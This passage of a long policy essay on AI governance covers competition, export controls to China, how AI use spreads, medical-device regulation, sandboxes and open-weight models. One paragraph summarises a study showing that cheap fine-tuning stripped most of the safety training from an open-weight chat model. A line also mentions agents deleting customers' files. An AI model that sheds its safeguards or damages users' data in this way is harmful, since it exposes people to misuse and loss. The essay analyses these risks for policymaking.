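Competition makes it harder for any one company to capture a regulator. Anthropic's June proposal, unlike OpenAI's, would let the government block a release. A legislature that heard from only one dominant developer might never have learned that a leading company could accept the stricter rule.

But more rivals don't automatically mean more safety. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* describes an optimistic view of competition, while Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns of a race to the bottom. Each view fits some risks better than others. A business will leave a developer whose agents keep deleting its files, so competition discourages that failure. Customers have much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder for a terrorist to misuse,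 because most of the victims would be other people. The law therefore has to address misuse however many developers there are.

Evaluators that serve several companies can help with both safety and competition. Suppose a good set of biology tests costs $3 million to build. If six developers each build their own, they spend $18 million and produce results that nobody can compare. If one evaluator builds the set for all of them, each pays $500,000, and a new company can use the tests too. The evaluator must keep each developer's plans secret from the others, because sharing details such as release dates could help them collude.

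A single evaluator could become too powerful, or too close to the biggest developers. *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) proposes a market of independent auditors, with standards bodies whose leadership rotates so that no company dominates them. Rotation is easy and sensible, but it would do little if the same few companies took turns leading.

Interoperability rules, which require a company to let its products work with those of its rivals, could make stop orders safer. If a hospital can move its scheduling system to another developer's model within a day, officials can halt a dangerous model without forcing the hospital to cancel operations, but they will hesitate if the move takes six months. However, every new connection gives attackers another way in, so a company should be able to refuse an unsafe one if it gives its reasons to a regulator.

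The bill closest to this in Congress is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, sponsored by Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar. It would stop large digital platforms from using their market power to favour their own products over their rivals'. The bill might matter, for example, if a company that controls a phone's operating system reserved important features for its own AI assistant. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an earlier version 16 to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. The bill had still not become law in November 2026, when Senator Chris Van Hollen said in the AI plan that Giella reported that it deserved full Senate consideration.

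The 2022 version allowed platforms to defend restrictions they needed for safety, privacy or security. That defence is necessary, but a platform could also use it to shut out a rival, which is a smaller version of the capture problem.

### The race with China

The national version of the argument is roughly that safety rules slow American developers, Chinese developers don't face the same rules, and so China catches up, which would be more dangerous than America moving fast if China then took the lead. Amodei accepts the last step, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) applies the argument to conflicting state laws, which it says threaten national security and competitiveness. Conflict between state laws is a better reason for a single national rule than for no rule.

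The argument overlooks some facts. China does regulate its developers, and since August 2023 it has required security assessments for many public AI services, though these largely concern political content. Many safety rules also take very little time to follow. An incident report takes hours to write, and a test before public release doesn't stop a company from using the model for its own research. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. It recommends avoiding overregulation now while building up the government's ability to regulate well later.

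Rules that slow research itself do more to weaken a country's competitive position, and how much depends on the size of its lead. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Such comparisons are imprecise because companies on both sides may have better models they haven't released. Each month of lead also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. At METR's current doubling time for task length, a seven-month lead means that American models can complete tasks nearly four times as long as Chinese models can.

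Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch a 180-day development cycle to at most 240 to 270 days. A 90-day wait would cut a developer's pace by a third, so a Chinese rival at full speed would gain one month every three months and close a seven-month gap in 21 months. With a 60-day wait, closing the gap would take 28 months. It would probably take longer in both cases, because work wouldn't stop completely during a wait and Chinese developers learn partly by copying American ones.

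So the United States' lead seems large enough to allow a moderate slowdown, at least for a year or two, but it isn't large enough for the slowdown some researchers want. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) believes making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead. He concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

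People who want more time without an agreement usually propose export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Having fewer chips slows Chinese developers, and American developers can spend the extra time on safety. If the controls slowed China by a quarter, they would fully offset the 60-day wait. Amodei wants to hold "the line on export controls" while seeking safety cooperation with China, and Van Hollen wants to strengthen them.

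But companies can evade the controls, and a president can loosen them. Carvão and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese company DeepSeek evaded them to obtain restricted chips. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The controls also give China a strong reason to make better chips of its own.

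Extra time is useful only if companies spend it on safety, which export controls don't require. Even if China were two years behind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing each other. People who defend the controls as a safety measure therefore also need a domestic safety law.

The controls might also make China less willing to negotiate. Lifland would pause AI research first, partly to show China that America was serious, and would try to slow China down only if talks failed. Amodei would negotiate and slow China down at the same time. He notes that the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents, which is a little evidence that this is possible.

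### Designs that serve both aims

A simple reform would give competition officials a formal role in writing safety rules. The 2024 Senate bill would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department and named eight agencies for it to work with, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. The list did not include the FTC or the Justice Department's antitrust division, even though the bill warned against shutting out new companies. The president could have added them but would not have been required to.

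Congress could instead give the FTC a seat on the safety body. Before the body adopted a rule, the FTC would publish an estimate of the rule's cost to a company like Finch and to one like Condor, and suggest any cheaper way it found to get the same protection. The body would have to reply in writing but could adopt the rule anyway, because competition officials aren't experts on whether a model can help someone make a virus. Britain's competition, privacy, communications and financial regulators already coordinate their digital work through a forum, which could invite the AI Security Institute to join.

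Joint restraint by competing companies needs closer supervision. The Defense Production Act is a precedent because it lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. In August 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for an agreement on producing and distributing medical supplies. The Attorney General first had to find, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose.

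An AI version of the antitrust exemption could work as follows. Suppose testing shows that one developer's model can help novices make a virus, and three rivals have similar models. A government official convenes and chairs a meeting of the four companies. They may discuss the test, possible fixes and a pause of up to 30 days, but not prices, customers or launch dates after the pause. Any other developer can join on the same terms. The government publishes the agreement within a week and sends the minutes to the relevant committees of Congress. Customers could still sue the companies over anything outside the permitted subjects, and the exemption would expire after two years unless Congress renewed it.

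The four companies would still have to agree to the pause, and the one with the most to lose could refuse. Felstead prefers a statute that would require developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold. They would then be obeying the law and would have no need to conspire. Congress would decide the terms of the pause, and no company could avoid it by refusing to take part.

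## Fitting safety rules with wider use of AI

Diffusion is the spread of AI use through firms, public services and households. Training a better model is invention, and diffusion happens only when someone such as a payroll clerk or a nurse starts using it. Diffusion also differs from competition policy, which affects who sells AI and at what price, and from exports, because a foreign buyer can leave chips or models idle. American policy has blurred the terms. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped that May, was mostly about where companies could ship chips.

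Useful inventions can spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, yet electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1899 and only about half by 1920, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

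### Ding on national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy than from inventing it first. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American factories in many industries adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to American colleges training plenty of ordinary engineers who could install them. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, which was better at training software engineers and getting computers into offices.

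If Ding is right, safety rules at the frontier do less harm in the race with China than they seem to. A 60-day wait before a developer uses a new model for its own research would do less damage than a rule that made a million firms nervous about using last year's models. Workforce training would also deserve more money. The draft Great American AI Act would provide some of this support. FedScoop reports that it would fund grants and prizes for AI research, education and workforce development, and put into law a national research resource that supplies data, training and computing resources.

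Three historical cases can't settle the matter, and the United States had a huge domestic market as well as good engineering colleges. The transitions Ding studied also took decades, which gave countries time to copy each other's inventions. With recursive self-improvement, a country whose AI was designing the next AI might advance too quickly for others to copy its inventions. METR's 3.6-month doubling time makes this a more serious possibility than when Ding published. But better models also reduce the skill that users need, which could speed up diffusion.

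### Narayanan and Kapoor on time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the products built on them, and both from the much slower changes in how organisations work. They expect the full effects of AI to take decades. Hospitals and power companies adopt new tools especially slowly because mistakes there can do so much harm, and this gives society time to notice problems and adapt.

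They therefore want policy to build resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better-defended computer systems all help. They oppose policies such as licensing that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they doubt these would work for long and think relying on a few companies would make the world more fragile.

Critics reply that the most worrying risks don't depend on wide adoption. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI companies could automate their own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. Attackers don't need a procurement department's approval either, so slow adoption may even increase the risk if criminals start using a new model in a week and hospitals take a year to use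 it for defence.

The events of 2026 partly support each side. The intrusion at Hugging Face began in a developer's own test, so slow adoption by customers did not protect against it. But Naam compared benchmarks with AI companies' internal data and found that models handled far shorter tasks in real work than their scores implied, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their case for resilience is more convincing than their timetable. Incident reports and well-defended hospitals are worth having whether society has 30 years to adapt or three, but in three years, much less of that adaptation would happen unless the law required it.

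### How many people use AI, and what stops the rest

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In the European Union, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat.

Estimates of how many workers use AI depend heavily on how often someone must use it to count as a user. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Using AI doesn't necessarily change a business much. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, only 39% of respondents reported any effect on their company's operating profit.

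Regulation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to wider use of AI. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked firms in 2023 what held back their use of AI, 39% cited difficulty finding a use for it, 21% cost and 16% a lack of skills. Models have improved a lot since then, so fewer firms should now struggle to find a use. Better models do less to help firms that lack skills or need to reorganise. If a hospital needs a year to approve a model and train its staff, and METR's trend continues, the newest models will be able to do tasks ten times as long by the time the hospital starts using the one it approved.

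### Do safety rules slow use or speed it up?

Surveys of obstacles to using AI can miss rules that keep a product off the market. Medical devices are a better test of how rules affect AI use, because American manufacturers need the FDA's permission to sell most AI tools for diagnosis.

The rules do cause delay. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first high-risk medical device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than later ones. The novelty of the technology explained little of this. Reviews became considerably faster once the FDA published objective guidelines for that type of device, so much of the delay came from not knowing what the regulator wanted. Small firms were also less likely to introduce the first device of a new type.

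But passing a safety review doesn't ensure that a device will be widely used. By mid-2023 the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices. For *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices* (2023), Kevin Wu and colleagues searched billions of American insurance claims and found only two uses with more than 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease (67,306) and detecting diabetic eye disease (15,097). Hospitals use some tools without billing for them separately, so actual use is higher.

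The opposite claim is that good rules speed up adoption because people trust products that someone has checked. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) says properly designed regulation can speed up adoption through public trust and investment in infrastructure, but gives no figures.

Aviation shows that an industry can grow very fast under strict safety rules. In 1978 Congress freed American airlines to set their own fares and routes but kept the safety rules. By 2019 they carried more than three times as many passengers. Worldwide, the risk of death fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024). Greater safety may have encouraged more people to fly, but cheaper fares and rising incomes explain much of the growth,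 and nobody can say how many passengers would have stayed at home if flying had remained as dangerous as it was in 1970.

People use AI they don't trust. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In it, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. So trust probably helps adoption only modestly in ordinary times. It may matter much more after a disaster, when frightened customers and politicians could turn against safe products along with dangerous ones.

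Both claims are too simple. Safety review takes months, and longer when its requirements are vague, which is a reason to publish the tests early. A legislature that abolished review would still have to deal with payment, training and the difficulty of changing how a hospital works.

### Strict duties for developers, light ones for users

Safety rules would hinder adoption least if they put the heavy duties on the few companies that train frontier models. Suppose a law required every American business that uses AI to spend ten hours a year on paperwork. If a quarter of the country's roughly six million employers use AI, those 1.5 million firms would spend 15 million hours a year, equivalent to about 7,500 full-time jobs. If six frontier developers each hired 100 people for safety compliance instead, that would be 600 jobs, and those people could change the model itself.

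The Tony Blair Institute takes this approach, with binding duties for well-resourced developers and an initial exemption for the rest. It also points out that many risks depend on who uses a model and for what. A model that is safe for drafting letters might be dangerous for calculating a child's dose of morphine, and its developer may not know that a hospital is using it that way. The hospital needs rules too, and a health regulator is better placed to set them than a frontier AI agency. A clear rule can also encourage use. A 2000 US law gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as ink ones, which removed a reason for cautious companies to stay on paper.

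### A head start for defenders

Staged access means giving a dangerous capability first to people who can use it for protection. If a new model is very good at finding software flaws, the developer might offer it only to software makers, banks and hospitals for a month or two, so they can fix the flaws before criminals get a similar model. The voluntary scheme in President Trump's June 2026 order gives the government a head start of up to 30 days.

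A head start is useful only if defenders can act on it. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. The WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's 236 trusts in England, because many organisations still hadn't protected their machines. A 30-day head start would have done little for them. It would be more useful to the people who maintain widely used software, since a single fix from them can protect millions of users, but they are often volunteers. FedScoop reports that the Great American AI Act draft would let the federal cybersecurity agency pay such maintainers for patching and security audits. This may be the cheapest way the draft contributes to resilience.

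Staged access works less well for biology. Software makers can release a patch overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop and test, and longer to administer widely. A developer may have to limit some biological capabilities to vetted researchers indefinitely.

Whoever draws up the list of defenders has a lot of power too. A bank on the list gains an advantage over one that isn't, and a developer could use the list to reward its best customers. The government should publish the criteria and let any organisation that meets them join.

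### Sandboxes and public procurement

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) started one for financial firms in 2016. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2020), Giulio Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that had entered with similar firms that entered later, and found that entry raised the capital a firm attracted by about 15%. Investors apparently liked the lower legal uncertainty, but the FCA chose which firms could enter, and its approval may itself have impressed investors. The result doesn't show whether customers were safer.

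The word "sandbox" covers very different arrangements. Under the EU's AI Act, companies in a sandbox that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith escape fines but must still pay for any damage they cause. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total, which is more like an exemption than an experiment. Sandboxes also suit particular uses of AI much better than frontier models. A regulator can limit a medical chatbot to 200 patients and monitor the results, but there is no safe small trial of whether a released model helps someone make a virus.

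Governments can also set standards as customers. In the mid-1980s, the US government ordered 5,000 Ford cars with driver's airbags for its own fleet, years before the law required them in every new car. The order gave Ford a reason to build these cars without requiring anything of other buyers.

OpenAI's blueprint for federal law contains a "procurement gate", a condition for selling to the government. Like the blueprint's other main duties, it relies on tests that don't exist yet, so it could stop agencies from buying anything or become a formality. Government could begin with requirements it can already check, such as a record of past incidents, a tested way to switch the system off and a right to move data to another supplier. Small firms would need to be able to afford to meet these requirements, or they would mostly help large contractors.

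### One agency or two

Governments that want AI to be safe and widely used have to decide whether the same officials should pursue both goals. The US Minerals Management Service is a warning against giving one agency both jobs. It collected revenue from offshore oil drilling and also policed its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the government split these jobs between separate agencies, partly because the revenue had given officials a reason to be lenient with drillers.

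Separating safety regulation from promotion can cause the opposite problem, because people blame a safety agency for accidents but seldom for the benefits its delays prevent. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave reactor safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote nuclear power. Reactors became extremely slow and expensive to build, for several reasons. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

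The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the British government in January 2025, made 50 recommendations for building and using more AI. It called for public computing capacity to grow twentyfold by 2030 and for regulators to report each year on how they had enabled AI-driven innovation. It also called for continued support for the AI Safety Institute. The government accepted nearly all of the plan.

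Until July 2026, one department was responsible for both the plan and the institute. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI model, Claude, in public services. A similar agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 covered public services, infrastructure investment and sharing technical information with the institute. The department was therefore seeking to work with companies whose models its own staff were testing.

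The arrangement lets the institute's findings reach officials who are about to buy a model, and it gives companies that want government business a reason to cooperate with the tests. No public evidence shows that ministers softened a finding to protect a deal, but outsiders have little way to check because the institute has no statute of its own.

According to the Tony Blair Institute, as of 2024 the government had allocated £400 million to the safety institute until the end of the decade, but only £10 million to help existing regulators develop their AI capabilities. Those regulators decide whether a hospital or a bank may use an AI product. If they lack staff who understand AI, applications will be held up, and companies will blame safety rules for the delays.

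One minister can reasonably be responsible for both AI safety and wider use of AI, since somebody has to weigh them against each other. A separate body with its own budget and a legal right to publish should do the testing, so that the minister weighs the two in public. That body could still share its tools with sector regulators, as the Tony Blair Institute recommends.

### Open-weight models

Most of the designs above assume that a developer keeps control of its model, so that it can choose who gets early access, fix a flaw or obey a stop order. The developer can no longer do any of these things once it has published the model's parameters.

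Open-weight models are very good for spreading the use of AI. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. A startup can adapt one to Welsh or to tax law without asking permission, and no supplier can raise its price or switch it off. Researchers can study the models directly, and customers get an alternative to the handful of companies that sell access to closed models.

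Open-weight models are easy to misuse. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's models with a single graphics processor and less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in one test. It was too weak to be very dangerous, but a more capable model with similar safeguards would be just as easy to alter.

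In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models, largely out of concern about Chinese ones. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations defended these models and asked for targeted measures against genuine risks instead of sweeping restrictions. According to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence had become the focus of coverage, and Anthropic had not signed by the end of July. Each side's position fits its commercial interests, though that doesn't make either side wrong. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released an open one.

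China gives the letter's supporters a strong practical argument. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American law can't stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing one. If American developers stopped publishing theirs, many users would switch to Chinese models. A ban would therefore do little to keep existing capabilities from criminals. It could still delay their access to the most dangerous new capabilities if American models remained months ahead.

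Slater points out that many safety proposals assume one company builds a product, distributes it and governs what happens afterwards, which isn't how open-source projects work. In recent California debates, open-source developers spotted such mismatches and persuaded legislators to change the bills while keeping the bills' safety aims. But taking part required legal and technical expertise, which volunteer projects often lack.

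**Marginal risk.** Evaluators often judge a new open-weight model by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing models and search engines. This is sensible for a single release, but it can miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. If each new model adds only 10% to the risk of the last, each one looks acceptable, yet after eight releases the risk has more than doubled. Evaluators should also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what was available in 2025.

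Developers can make some open models safer before publishing them. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, some of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. This caused no obvious loss of other abilities, and the model resisted attempts to teach it the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. Filtering isn't a complete defence, because the model could still use dangerous information it was given. It also wouldn't help much with hacking, because attacking software takes mostly the same knowledge as writing it.

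**The SAFE AI draft.** After the draft text came out on 2 December 2026, critics objected that it would end the publication of open-weight models. Their objection is about the combined effect of the provisions, since none of those that Hashim and colleagues describe is a ban. An evaluator applying the government's standards would have to assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards. Liability for the model's unintended actions would also be harder to manage, because a company that has published its model cannot watch for such actions or close an account, as a company that sells access can. Its lawyers might well advise against publishing even if the model passed every test.

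The sponsors argue that safety should not depend on promises. When they released the outline in November, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself." Her co-sponsor Celeste Maloy said the bill would give companies clear rules and an outside check on their work. Their announcement did not mention open weights, but the argument extends to them because a stop order can't undo publication, so the last chance to check a model is before its release. But the requirements are for frontier models, so they should not affect most open-weight models, which are much smaller.

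The critics are probably right about the most capable models if the liability rule covers copies that strangers have altered. The third sponsor, Don Beyer, said in November that they were still seeking comments on the text, so there is time to make this big decision openly rather than by accident. Congress could make developers liable for skipping a test or ignoring its result, but exempt them from liability for what a stranger does after retraining a model that passed. It could require evaluators to test open-weight candidates with the safeguards removed. It could also ask a developer to offer a new frontier model through its own servers for, say, six months before publishing the parameters. Hospitals and startups would get the open version six months later, but defenders would have time to use the model first, and the developer would know much more about what it was releasing.
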